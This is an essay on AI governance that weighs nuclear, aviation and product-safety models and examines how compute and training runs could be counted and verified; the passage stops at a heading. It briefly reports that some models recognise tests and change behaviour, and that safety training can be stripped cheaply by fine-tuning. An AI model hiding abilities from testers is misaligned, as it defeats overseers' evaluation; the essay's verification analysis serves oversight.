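Governments wrote the rules for nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens to keep them away from almost everyone. AI companies want as many customers as they can get, and people already use their models to write letters, check software and do homework. Critics of both comparisons think this difference matters more than any similarity in the harm the technologies could do. If AI's dangers come mostly from how people use it, rules about who may possess it regulate the wrong thing.

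### A general-purpose technology in daily use

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a 2025 AI Frontiers article by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, calls it "conceptually flawed" to base AI policy on the nuclear comparison, especially because AI is a general-purpose technology. Kaushik made the same objection in 2023, according to Hatz, and Stewart added that year that AI is digital and hard to detect, and that private groups do much of the research. A limit on enriched uranium inconveniences very few businesses, but a limit on capable AI models would affect hospitals, banks and schools, which would all have reason to oppose it.

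Strict rules can still suit part of a general-purpose technology such as electricity, where governments license the nuclear reactors that generate some of the supply. Belfield would likewise regulate only the five to ten companies at the frontier. But the critics have a good answer. People can't cause a meltdown by using a reactor's electricity, but the AI model that helps one person with homework may help another break into a computer. Rules for frontier models therefore affect ordinary customers in a way that rules for reactors don't.

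Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists, developed this criticism furthest in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because businesses adopt new methods much more slowly than researchers invent them. They also doubt that developers alone can make a model safe. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether the sender is advertising shoes or stealing passwords, so email filters and other downstream defences have to catch the fraud. They oppose nonproliferation because it is hard to enforce and would leave everyone dependent on a few companies and exposed to their mistakes. They prefer *resilience*, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from misuse.

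Resilience is useful whoever turns out to be right about AI. But a policy focused on how customers use AI would not have covered the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, which involved no customers.

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024)* points to another mismatch. A country with a nuclear warhead still needs a missile or an aircraft to deliver it, and exporting countries restrict the sale of missile technology. Very little can stop an AI model from spreading once a developer releases it openly, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards by training it a little more on dangerous data. A government that applied the nuclear rules to AI would therefore lack the second point of control that missile restrictions provide.

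Experts also disagree about the danger. FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, from a Finnish research institute, notes that some see little hard evidence that AI threatens human existence. They worry that nuclear parallels distract from more realistic accidents, such as the failure of an AI system that runs a country's infrastructure. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford, warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack could bring back the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race.

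Disagreement among experts about the risks of AI makes strict rules harder to pass, but it is weak evidence that the rules are unnecessary. The scientists at Asilomar largely agreed about the risks of their work and still overestimated them. AI experts could be overestimating or underestimating the risks.

### Company heads, warheads and the Manhattan Project

Nuclear weapons have mostly been under state control. Vermeer notes that the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a government commission ownership of all fissionable material. Companies own the leading AI models, so a government that wanted similar control would have to take it from them. Private ownership changes who makes the decisions, but it does not rule out inspection, since international inspectors enter private chemical plants.

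Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, sees the comparison between the heads of AI companies and a president with sole launch authority as a useful warning about concentrated power, but thinks it fails on accountability. Voters choose a president, Congress can impeach one, and officers can refuse an order that violates the laws of war. The heads of AI companies answer to investors, so comparing them to a president leads people to overestimate the checks on them.

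The timing of the harm also differs. A missile can kill within half an hour of launch, while a model does harm later, when people misuse it. A company can use that delay to withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights it has published.

Gibbons also describes a dispute in which the government wanted fewer restrictions on AI than the company supplying it. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because of its concerns about the use of its models in lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance. The Pentagon then designated the company a "supply chain risk", which the courts found unlawful. People who take nuclear weapons as their model tend to assume that the state will be the more cautious party.

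She discusses the Manhattan Project through Albert Einstein, who late in life said his biggest regret was signing the 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be building a bomb. Germany never came close, and American investigators had good evidence of this by the end of 1944, but the project continued. This is a reason to be wary of calls for an AI Manhattan Project, because a government may start one out of fear of a rival's progress and then find it hard to stop after learning that the rival is far behind.

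Gibbons agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI is unlike a bomb, but her advice to a legislator would be nearly the opposite of theirs. She wants tighter security for test environments, strict limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and possibly delays before companies release more capable models. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust restrictions on models in general.

### A less impressive nuclear record

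The critics also question how well the nuclear regime has worked. Two experts argued in *Foreign Affairs* in September 2026 that the regime's admirers credit treaties and inspectors with results that had other causes. Minval, an Azerbaijani news site, published the essay in Russian.

South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, which combined promises of protection with threats to withdraw military support. Sweden and Switzerland found the bomb too expensive. Argentina and Brazil abandoned their programmes after becoming democracies, and South Africa dismantled six warheads as apartheid ended. Israel bombed the Iraqi and Syrian programmes. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea built the bomb because they were determined to and could withstand the pressure.

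The essay also attributes the absence of nuclear war partly to luck. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine nearly fired a nuclear torpedo at American ships. An American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear weapons.

This is a good corrective, but it understates the inspectors' role. After Israel's air strike of 1981, Iraq started a larger, secret nuclear programme, which international inspectors dismantled after the Gulf War of 1991. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) also made American pressure easier to apply, because Washington could ask South Korea to join a treaty that most of the world was accepting. The treaty and the pressure worked together, so a country that copied only the treaty for AI should expect worse results.

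The two experts see nuclear history as a source of inspiration but not a template. In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks, and that the same is true of nuclear weapons.

### How aviation standards are made and enforced

Regroup Playbook, a newsletter, suggests the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) as a better model. Aviation, like AI, is a mostly commercial technology that millions of people use every day. More than 50 countries met in Chicago in late 1944 to agree on rules for it. The United States, which built most of the aircraft, wanted open skies. Britain feared American dominance and wanted an international authority to assign routes and regulate fares. They never really settled this dispute and left landing rights to deals between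 pairs of countries. Meanwhile, the technical committees agreed on weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences.

ICAO's standards now fill 19 annexes to the Chicago Convention. A new standard goes through these steps:

1. Experts from governments and industry draft it, and ICAO asks its member states for comments.
2. ICAO's Council, which the member states elect, adopts it by a two-thirds vote.
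3. The standard takes effect unless a majority of member states object within a set period of at least three months.
4. A country that will not comply has to tell ICAO how its own rules differ.
5. National regulators put the standard into domestic law and check their own airlines, and ICAO audits the regulators.

The whole process takes about two years. A country that does nothing counts as having agreed, so a few slow governments cannot hold up the rest.

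ICAO cannot fine an airline or ground a plane. Its standards have force because countries must recognise each other's certificates only if the issuing country meets the minimum standards. In May 2021, for example, American officials decided that Mexico's regulator fell short of ICAO standards. They did not need a Security Council vote to stop Mexican airlines from adding new flights to the United States. Existing flights could continue, and the restriction ended in September 2023, when the regulator passed a new review.

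An AI version might require developers to test agents on computers without internet access. National regulators would check the developers, and other countries could refuse to let a poorly supervised company sell its services to their citizens. This would work fairly well for a company that wants foreign customers. It would do little about published weights, which people can download anywhere. It would also do little about a government that trains a model for its own army, just as the Chicago Convention does not cover military aircraft.

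Regroup Playbook would also copy Chicago's division of labour, with common safety rules and separate deals on export controls and access to compute. This should make the safety rules easier to negotiate. But airlines follow ICAO's rules because they need foreign airports, and Belfield and O'Keefe use access to chips to give countries a similar reason to follow AI rules. Negotiators who moved chips into separate deals would have to find another incentive.

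Aviation has useful habits as well as institutions. Under ICAO's rules, investigators examine accidents to prevent future ones, not to assign blame. Regulators still punish gross negligence, but pilots and airlines can report honest mistakes with less fear of the consequences. Controllers also practise for failures. When bad data disrupted American radar and radio links in 2026, more than 3,500 planes already in the air landed safely over about four hours. A hospital that relies on an AI model could rehearse working without it, which is the kind of resilience Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

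The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can go wrong when countries rely on each other's regulators. American officials had left much of the safety assessment to Boeing's own staff, and most other countries accepted the American certificate. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. If one government approved a dangerous AI model and others trusted its judgement, the mistake could spread in the same way but faster.

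### Product-safety law and overlapping institutions

Hatz points out that the EU AI Act draws on product-safety law more than on nuclear rules. Under product-safety law, a manufacturer has to show that a product meets basic safety requirements before selling it, and the authorities can order a recall. The requirements are stricter for some uses than for others, so software that recommends films needs little checking, while software that helps select job applicants needs much more. Varying the requirements by use addresses the complaint that AI has too many uses for a single set of rules.

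Product-safety law fits frontier models less well, because they have no single purpose. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, had no special rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, partly in response to ChatGPT, and used training compute as one test of which models need extra scrutiny. They had started by regulating the uses of AI but ended up also regulating some models for what they might be able to do, an approach from outside the product-safety tradition.

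Other researchers doubt that any single model will be enough. They expect a *regime complex*, in which several overlapping institutions govern the same issue and none has overall authority. Hatz attributes the idea to Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) and to Klein and Patrick (2024), among others. One body might assess the science, another might write technical standards, and a group of exporting countries might control chips.

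Cihon and his co-authors weighed this arrangement against a single central body. A central body has more authority, and small countries can more easily afford to attend its meetings. When there are many bodies, a government can choose to work through the most lenient one. But a central body may be slow, and a badly designed one is difficult to replace. They concluded that getting stuck with an inadequate institution could be worse than having many separate ones.

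The nuclear regime is itself a regime complex, so the choice between a regime complex and the nuclear model is less stark than it sounds. Vermeer lists the IAEA, the NPT, test-ban treaties, nuclear-free zones, a suppliers' group and controls on missile technology. Governments added these over several decades, and the IAEA does not run the other parts. People who call for "an IAEA for AI" are usually asking for one part of this system and assuming that the rest will exist.

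Some security experts would depart further from existing models. The Perry World House and RAND collection finds traditional arms control ill-suited to artificial general intelligence, and one of its alternatives is an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian applications. The critics' own main argument, that the same model can often do both kinds of work, counts against this idea.

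### Four technologies and the conditions for each

Vermeer's 2024 study for RAND compares AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, looking at the features of each that affected how governments could control it. He does not choose one as the best comparison, because AI covers many systems with different costs and risks. The table gives his findings on those features for the four technologies, and its last column covers the same features for frontier AI.

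| Feature | Nuclear | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, but experts disagree about how large |
| Dual-use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| High barriers to developing it | Yes | Falling over time | No | No | Yes for training a leading model; much lower for running a copy |
| Physical assets that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Chips, but not weights |

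The Internet is his example of successful government restraint. The Pentagon paid for much of the early research, and engineers developed the technical rules by openly circulating proposals and commenting on them. In 1995 the government handed the main American network over to private companies, giving up some control. When American officials later wanted changes that would make lawful wiretapping easier, the engineers' standards body refused.

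Vermeer connects this history with the *Collingridge dilemma*. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but by the time they can see what harm it does, changing it is difficult. The Internet's designers, for example, might have made censorship harder if they had organised its address system differently. AI researchers have at least discussed serious dangers from early on, which the Internet's designers mostly did not.

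In addition to his conditions of danger, expense and physical assets, the nuclear model requires all parties to agree that certain risks must be avoided. An international agency should then assure countries that they can share in AI's benefits without building their own laboratories. If AI poses little danger, governments could follow the example of the Internet by paying for promising research that investors neglect, protecting privacy, and leaving most standards to private groups. For AI that is dangerous but cheap to develop, he prefers the genetic-engineering model and takes the encryption controls as a warning.

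AI could also move from one of these situations to another. An ability that only the richest companies can build this year may become cheap in a few years as algorithms and chips improve. A nuclear-style agency could then suit new abilities but not older ones that are still dangerous.

Vermeer also gives three reasons to doubt the biological comparison. Genetic engineers almost always work with physical things, such as cells or patients, and strict laws already cover that work. They broadly agreed that the risks were real, even when they disagreed about the remedy. His third reason, that genetic engineering is not dual-use, is unconvincing given the history of biological weapons, though he sets weapons aside as a separate subject and notes that his answer describes policy at the time of Asilomar.

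Even the genetic engineers' shared norms had limits. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had created the first babies with edited genes. The work violated Chinese rules, and he later went to prison. Other researchers had known about it and did not stop it. When leading scientists called for a worldwide moratorium, others said it would not help. Vermeer thinks the 1970s discussion succeeded partly because it was about technical safety, which is easier to agree on than ethics. Agreement would be even harder to reach on an AI pause that tried to settle jobs, bias and extinction together.

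He chose his four technologies mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI. That makes the study practical, but it also explains why aviation is missing.

### Hatz's reply to the critics

Hatz accepts most of the differences that the critics list, but denies that they make the nuclear comparison useless. To see how scholars actually use it, she searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that combined "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control", "IAEA" and "nonproliferation". She kept works that were mainly about AI, drew explicitly on nuclear history or theory, and made recommendations. The references in these works led her to others, and she ended up with 43. They deal with four kinds of problem:

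- *The early years of a new technology.* Katja Grace studied Leo Szilard's attempts to get physicists to keep their work on fission secret, and found that they had limited or ambiguous success at best.
- *International security.* Jeffrey Ding studied American efforts to share nuclear safety methods with Russia and China. Sharing the more complex methods took close cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked revealing secrets.
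- *International institutions.* Many works discuss an IAEA for AI, but most of them stress its limits.
- *Domestic safety rules.* This is a relatively new group and a fairly optimistic one, perhaps because recent laws have created a demand for practical advice.

Early works mostly looked at the 1940s, when scientists first understood what a bomb could do, while more recent ones look at later decades, when governments were running inspections and negotiating treaties. Hatz suggests that AI may be developing so quickly that the most relevant part of nuclear history changes before researchers finish writing about it. The trend has exceptions, such as a 2025 study by Boudreaux and colleagues that went back to the Baruch Plan of 1946.

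She uses these works as evidence that the comparison can supply concepts, warnings and wider options even where the two technologies differ. But she leaves out works that discuss the comparison without examining a nuclear case in enough depth, which is especially likely to exclude short critical articles. Because her sample is made up of people who drew lessons from nuclear history, it will naturally suggest that this history has lessons to offer.

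### What would count against the comparison?

According to Hatz, finding that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself an important lesson. This seems to make the comparison valuable whatever the evidence shows. If the two cases match, governments can borrow the policy, and if they don't, researchers have learned something. By that standard, comparing AI with any regulated field would be valuable, however unrelated the field. Ruling out a policy is useful only if somebody had a serious reason to try it. An IAEA for AI easily meets this condition, since company founders and national leaders have proposed one.

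Mismatches can still count against particular uses of the comparison, because a borrowed concept fails if it depends on something that AI lacks. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), for example, lacks the huge extra loss that makes mutual assured destruction a deterrent. This weakens the theory, even though the borrowed vocabulary helped people express it.

Some warnings from nuclear history require the nuclear and AI cases to be more similar than Hatz allows. She says that differences between the cases make a warning informative, which is true when the warning is that a nuclear success will not transfer to AI. But the lesson of the Baruch Plan is that a nuclear *failure* will repeat itself, because rivals reject plans that preserve one country's lead. That warning holds only if the plan failed for that reason and AI rivals would react the same way. If Stalin would have refused any plan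 that denied him a bomb, the warning is much weaker.

A historical comparison requires the least similarity to AI when it is used to widen the range of policy options. The 1946 plans for international control of atomic energy show that officials can seriously discuss such control, but not that they will adopt it. Those officials were also responding to Hiroshima, and AI has had no comparable shock.

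The comparison can also take attention away from a better one. Hatz reviewed only works that draw on nuclear history, so her review cannot show whether studying something else would have been more informative. A company that wants its engineers to report near misses, for example, will learn more from how airline pilots report them than from the Baruch Plan.

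## Can AI development be counted and inspected?

An international agency, a club that controls chips and a threat to sabotage data centres all require outsiders to know roughly how much AI development another country is doing. Nuclear inspectors can make the equivalent assessment for plutonium and uranium, though it took them decades and one serious failure to get good at it. Critics of an IAEA for AI object that AI is intangible software. Belfield answers that this may be true of a finished model, but not of the expensive equipment and energy needed to make one. If he is right, inspectors have to detect AI development while it is under way.

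### How nuclear inspectors keep count

To check a country's declarations, IAEA inspectors calculate the *material unaccounted for* at each plant:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 60 kg. It should have 80 kg left. If inspectors find 79.5 kg, half a kilogram is unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen it, but it may also have stuck to the inside of the pipes, or the scales may be slightly off.

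The Agency uses the *significant quantity* to decide how much loss matters. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, defines this as approximately the amount of material at which the possibility of someone making a bomb cannot be ruled out. The quantity allows for material lost in manufacture. Each material also has a detection time, which is roughly how long a state would need to turn it into a weapon.

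| Material | Significant quantity | Time within which inspectors aim to detect a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Unused highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

According to a paper from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that these amounts should be about eight times lower for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, or about 1 kg and 3 kg. If the group is right, a country could take enough for several bombs before it reached the amount that inspectors look for.

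This calculation is not enough at a large plant. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1%, the error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore put seals on containers, which show whether anyone has opened them since the last visit, and install cameras to record what happens between visits. They also compare the building with its design drawings, in case someone has added a pipe that could carry material out.

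The IAEA reports that it carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 facilities and other places in 2024. Nuclear Engineering International notes that in the five nuclear-weapon states, inspectors cover only selected facilities, under voluntary agreements.

### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in the 1980s inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They found the declared fuel where it should have been, but in practice they checked only what a country had declared. They did not search other buildings at the same site or go to the places where Iraq was installing *calutrons*, large electromagnetic machines that enrich uranium. The United States had used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb.

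After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. That June a team photographed lorries carrying calutrons away from a military base near Fallujah, while Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads.

The IAEA's main answer to this failure was the Additional Protocol. It gives inspectors access to undeclared places, often at 24 hours' notice, and requires a country to report work that involves no nuclear material, such as making centrifuge parts. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces with a cloth and test the cloth for particles of enriched uranium, which are very hard to clean up.

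Even with these powers, the IAEA takes a long time to conclude that a country is doing no secret nuclear work. In 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. According to a summary from JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, the IAEA found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activity in 75 of them and was still assessing 61. It could not draw a conclusion about the remaining state.

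A country can also withdraw its cooperation, which can leave inspectors unable to check even material as easy to weigh as uranium. Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol in February 2021 (IAEA, 2025). By November 2025 inspectors had returned to many Iranian sites that the June attacks had not damaged, but the IAEA's head told its Board that the status of Iran's enriched uranium still needed urgent attention.

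*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines the record of three kinds of inspection system, covering nonproliferation, the American and Russian arsenals, and nuclear tests. The strongest widely used system of each kind had no known major failure, while weaker predecessors missed serious violations. This is encouraging, but only a few attempts at serious cheating are known, and undetected violations would not appear in the record.

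### Are chips like uranium?

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) compares training a model with enriching uranium. Mills turn mined ore into a powder called yellowcake, and centrifuges turn some of it into reactor fuel or bomb material. In AI, factories make chips, and developers use them to train a model that may be dangerous. Each stage is slow and expensive, and outsiders could monitor it.

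They give four reasons why chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms:

- *Detectability.* Large training runs need big data centres that use a lot of electricity.
- *Excludability.* Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it.
- *Quantifiability.* Anyone can measure a chip's speed and memory, so officials can add up how much computing power a company has.
- *Concentration.* Some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company.

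In a footnote, Sastry and colleagues correct their comparison of chips to uranium. Chips do the processing, so they are more like centrifuges, and a data centre is like an enrichment plant. This matters greatly for inspection, because inspectors at an enrichment plant can weigh the uranium that goes in and comes out. Training a model doesn't use up the data, and the finished model weighs nothing. The closest AI equivalent to this accounting would be to add up how long the chips ran.

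*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that diverted chips are also harder to detect at a border than uranium because they emit no radiation. Between October 2024 and May 2025, an American network used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, according to Gomes's *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). At about $30,000 each, that would be more than 5,000 chips. The controls did eventually work, since the Justice Department broke up the network, but only after months of smuggling.

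### How large is a training run?

Whether 5,000 missing chips matter depends on how many a dangerous model needs. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The following estimate uses Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022:

1. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision that developers commonly use for training. Large runs typically achieve around 40% of this, or 4 × 10¹⁴.
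2. Dividing 10²⁶ by 4 × 10¹⁴ gives 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds of work for one chip.
3. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so finishing in that time takes about 32,000 chips.
4. A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, a figure that Sastry and colleagues take from Nvidia. For 32,000 chips, this comes to 41 megawatts. Adding about 10% for cooling and other equipment makes it 45.

A site that uses 45 megawatts is hard to hide, but researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, training an equally good model would take an eighth as much compute after two years.

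| | Now | After two years of threefold gains |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Chips needed to finish in 90 days | 32,000 | 3,600 |
| Power for the 90-day run | 45 megawatts | 5 megawatts |
| Chips needed to finish in a year | 7,900 | 880 |
| Power for the year-long run | 11 megawatts | 1.2 megawatts |

The smuggled chips would have been too few for the run in the first column, even over 90 days at full use, but more than enough for the one in the second. A developer willing to take longer could manage with 880 chips, which many ordinary data centres could house. Newer chips would reduce these numbers further, so inspectors would have to count computing power instead of chips, much as the IAEA counts the uranium-235 in a container rather than the total weight of uranium.

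The executive order also shows how easy it is to choose a threshold badly. It required companies to report computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. The 32,000 chips in the example peak at about a third of that speed, so a company could have reached the order's threshold for training runs on a cluster too small to report.

Regulators could lower the compute thresholds as methods improve. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest testing new models on a broad set of tasks and lowering the limit whenever a new model matches an older one with less compute. They want expert panels to have the power to do this quickly, and point out that the European Commission can already change the AI Act's threshold without full parliamentary approval. This is sensible, but each reduction would bring more companies and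 universities under the rules, and eventually inspectors would have too many places to visit.

Sastry and colleagues accept that controls on compute may only delay people's access to a capability, not prevent it. A two-year delay could still be valuable if governments used it to prepare, for instance by improving the screening of DNA orders. The physical limit on building nuclear weapons has lasted much longer, because a bomb still needs kilograms of fissile material.

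### Checking what the chips did

Suppose inspectors know where all the large data centres are. They still need to know what the chips are doing, because the same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, break the problem into four things that an inspector has to confirm:

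- The developer produced its declared models and their outputs in the way it claims.
- Those models have the properties that the agreement requires, such as passing a safety test.
- The known data centres did no other large-scale work.
- Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large collection of chips scattered over many places.

Anyone trying to cheat will look for whichever of these is hardest to check. Iraq, for example, accounted for its declared nuclear fuel while building calutrons, which enrich uranium, at undeclared sites.

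Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence, or layers, each of which could ideally check all four points on its own. Security features inside a chip could record its work, devices attached to network cables could read what the chips send each other, and sensors could measure the chips' power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying by national intelligence agencies.

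The sensors would work together with a method in which inspectors repeat part of the training. The developer saves copies of the model as training goes on, along with the data it used between them. Inspectors pick a few of these stretches at random and run them again on computers that both sides trust. If the result matches the next saved copy, the developer probably described that stretch honestly. The inspectors then add up all the declared work and compare it with the total that the sensors suggest:

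undeclared work = estimated total work − declared work

This is similar to the plutonium calculation and has the same weakness. If a data centre has 100,000 chips and the estimate is accurate to within 5%, the work of 5,000 chips could go undetected. The efficient run in the table needs only 3,600. Baker and colleagues limit their claims to work that uses thousands of chips for several months, partly because smaller jobs can fall within the margin of error.

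Reliable records inside the chips would be much more powerful. If 3,600 of 100,000 chips took part in a secret run, inspectors who examined just 82 chips at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. This holds only if the developer cannot falsify the records and all the chips are on the inspectors' list. Yonadav Shavit, whose technical work Baker drew on in 2023, proposed a broadly similar scheme.

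Al Ramiah and colleagues propose going further, with chips that block forbidden work. A chip might stop after a fixed number of operations, or might need a new licence periodically to keep running. Seven of the paper's eight authors are independent or belong to a small safety group, and the eighth is from PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development. They call their plan a "Compute Pause Button", but concede that some of the mechanisms are not ready, particularly those that require changes to chips. Chips already sold would lack these controls. Old chips will make up a shrinking share of the world's computing power, but the efficient run needs only a few thousand of them.

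| Method | What people can do now | What nobody has shown yet |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips in declared data centres | Match serial numbers to sales records | That rival states would accept an international count |
| Satellite images and electricity records | Find most very large data centres | How to tell from outside what the chips are doing |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Start with fairly little preparation | How often they would expose a small, loyal team |
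| Security features in current chips | Protect data and check some of the software | That they can prove to a hostile government what a chip did |
| Network devices, power sensors and repeated training | Study and test parts of the method | A complete system that a determined state could not fool |
| Limits and licences built into chips | Draw up designs | Chips in wide use that resist tampering |

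Baker and colleagues say that the methods using chips and attached devices can probably be evaded until researchers make substantial progress. They interviewed 18 experts and found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified. But a plausible theoretical answer is not much evidence of how a system would hold up against a major intelligence agency, and the paper had not been formally peer reviewed.

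Secrecy is another difficulty, because inspectors might copy a developer's weights. In a 2023 study, Baker is fairly optimistic about this, noting that nearly all countries told the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities were, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where they kept nuclear weapons. Locations are less sensitive than weights, though, because a rival doesn't get a weapon by learning where it is kept.

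Baker recommends starting with a limited system and improving it, since the strongest nuclear systems all replaced weaker ones. Belfield notes, for example, that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. An AI agency could begin by counting chips in declared data centres, provided that its founding rules let inspectors do more later. Iraq is a good reason to include this power from the start.

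### Can inspectors judge a model's abilities?

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates the IAEA's accountability as strong because its inspectors can check physical quantities, such as the number of centrifuges and the proportions of different isotopes. Rost argues that there is no equivalent measure of an AI model's abilities, because a test can show that a model can do something but cannot prove that it can't. Some models also recognise when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. Testers may even have to understand work that the model does better than they do, a problem that nuclear inspectors do not face.

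The difficulty of proving that a model lacks an ability is a strong objection to any treaty that forbids particular abilities. Suppose states agree never to build a model that can design a new virus. If an inspector asks a model to design one and gets a bad answer, the inspector cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability, is hiding it, or would have succeeded with a better question.

The objection has less force against a limit on the size of training runs, which inspectors could check without judging the model. Rost's contrast with the IAEA is also slightly overstated. The Agency can measure declared plutonium, but it cannot prove that a country has no secret enrichment plant. For the 75 countries it cleared in 2024, it said only that it had found no indication of one. Nuclear inspectors accept this uncertainty because a secret plant tends to leave several kinds of evidence, such as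 purchases, buildings and particles, while a hidden ability in a model might leave none.

A treaty that limits model size avoids the problem of testing but may restrict the wrong models. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that even if inspectors could confirm that a model stayed under the limit, someone would still have to show that the limit made people safer.

### Once the weights are out

All this inspection takes place before or during training. Once a model is trained, its weights can spread from a single copy, as can the bacteria covered by the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection regime.

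A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could copy it in a little over two hours over an ordinary connection of one gigabit a second. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running one copy of a frontier model might take only a few dozen chips, so someone who steals the weights needs roughly a thousandth of the 32,000 chips in the example to run the model. Running a smaller, downloaded model may take only a home computer.

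A thief could also remove the model's safeguards. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. They did it through OpenAI's own service, so models with unpublished weights are vulnerable too. An inspector looking for large training runs would not notice a job that small.

Developers could slow copying with a device on the cable that limits outgoing data. At one megabit a second, copying the terabyte would take about three months, and inspectors could check the device as they check a seal on a container. A system with many customers has to send out data faster than that, so the limit would work better for a model still in testing than for one on sale. It also would not stop a company from deliberately publishing its weights.

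Counting chips could still help limit how many copies of a model someone runs. A criminal with a few dozen chips could run one copy of a stolen model, but a government that wanted a hundred thousand copies working on new weapons would need a very large data centre. However, the cost of running a model at a given level of capability is falling quickly. Gomes quotes Stanford's AI Index, which found that the price for a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

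### Three trends that could defeat the count

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the leading models with published weights trailed the leading closed models by about three months on average. If that continues, an agency that inspects only the most advanced developers would keep dangerous abilities out of general circulation for just a few months.

Open-weight models also have to be trained, and near the frontier this still takes a lot of chips. Inspectors could find the training run like any other, and a government could stop the company from releasing the weights. This would be difficult mainly because the rules would have to cover every country with a capable developer. Gomes also warns that restrictions may drive people to smuggled chips and unsupervised services, and would prefer to allow open models while building safeguards into the hardware. Those safeguards would help only once most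 of the chips capable of running the models had them.

The second trend is spreading training over many sites. If a developer divided the 32,000 chips among 20 buildings, each would hold 1,600 chips and draw a little over 2 megawatts, so satellites would be much less useful. Exchanging data between distant sites slows training, although newer methods exchange far less data. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect and its partners trained a model with ten billion weights on computers on three continents. By a standard estimate, this took about 6 × 10²² operations, less than 1/1,600 of 10²⁶. Larger attempts have followed, so this gap may not last.

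A developer that scatters its chips still has to buy the same number. A sales register would show the purchase of 32,000 chips unless the developer used many false buyers. Distributed training is therefore a more serious problem for inspectors who search for buildings than for officials who track chips from the factory.

The third trend, growth in *inference* (running finished models), may be the hardest to deal with. Inference already used most of the computing power devoted to AI several years ago. Google estimated that it accounted for 60% of the energy its machine learning used from 2019 to 2021, according to Sastry and colleagues, and Nvidia's estimate for AI work was 80–90%. As more people use AI, more companies have a legitimate reason to own thousands of chips, which makes it easier to hide a training run among them.

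Training and inference have also become harder to tell apart. Developers now improve many models by having them attempt a large number of problems, then training them on the successful attempts. Most of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which is inference. Models can also solve harder problems with more time, so a model trained below the limit may do as well as one trained above it. A treaty that counted only training operations would miss the inference that improves performance in both cases.

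Baker and colleagues think that inspectors could check inference by rerunning samples of it, as they would with training. But a model can give slightly different answers to the same question because the chips add numbers in a different order. Inspectors would need to know how much the answers vary when nobody is cheating.

### A trial that could settle the question

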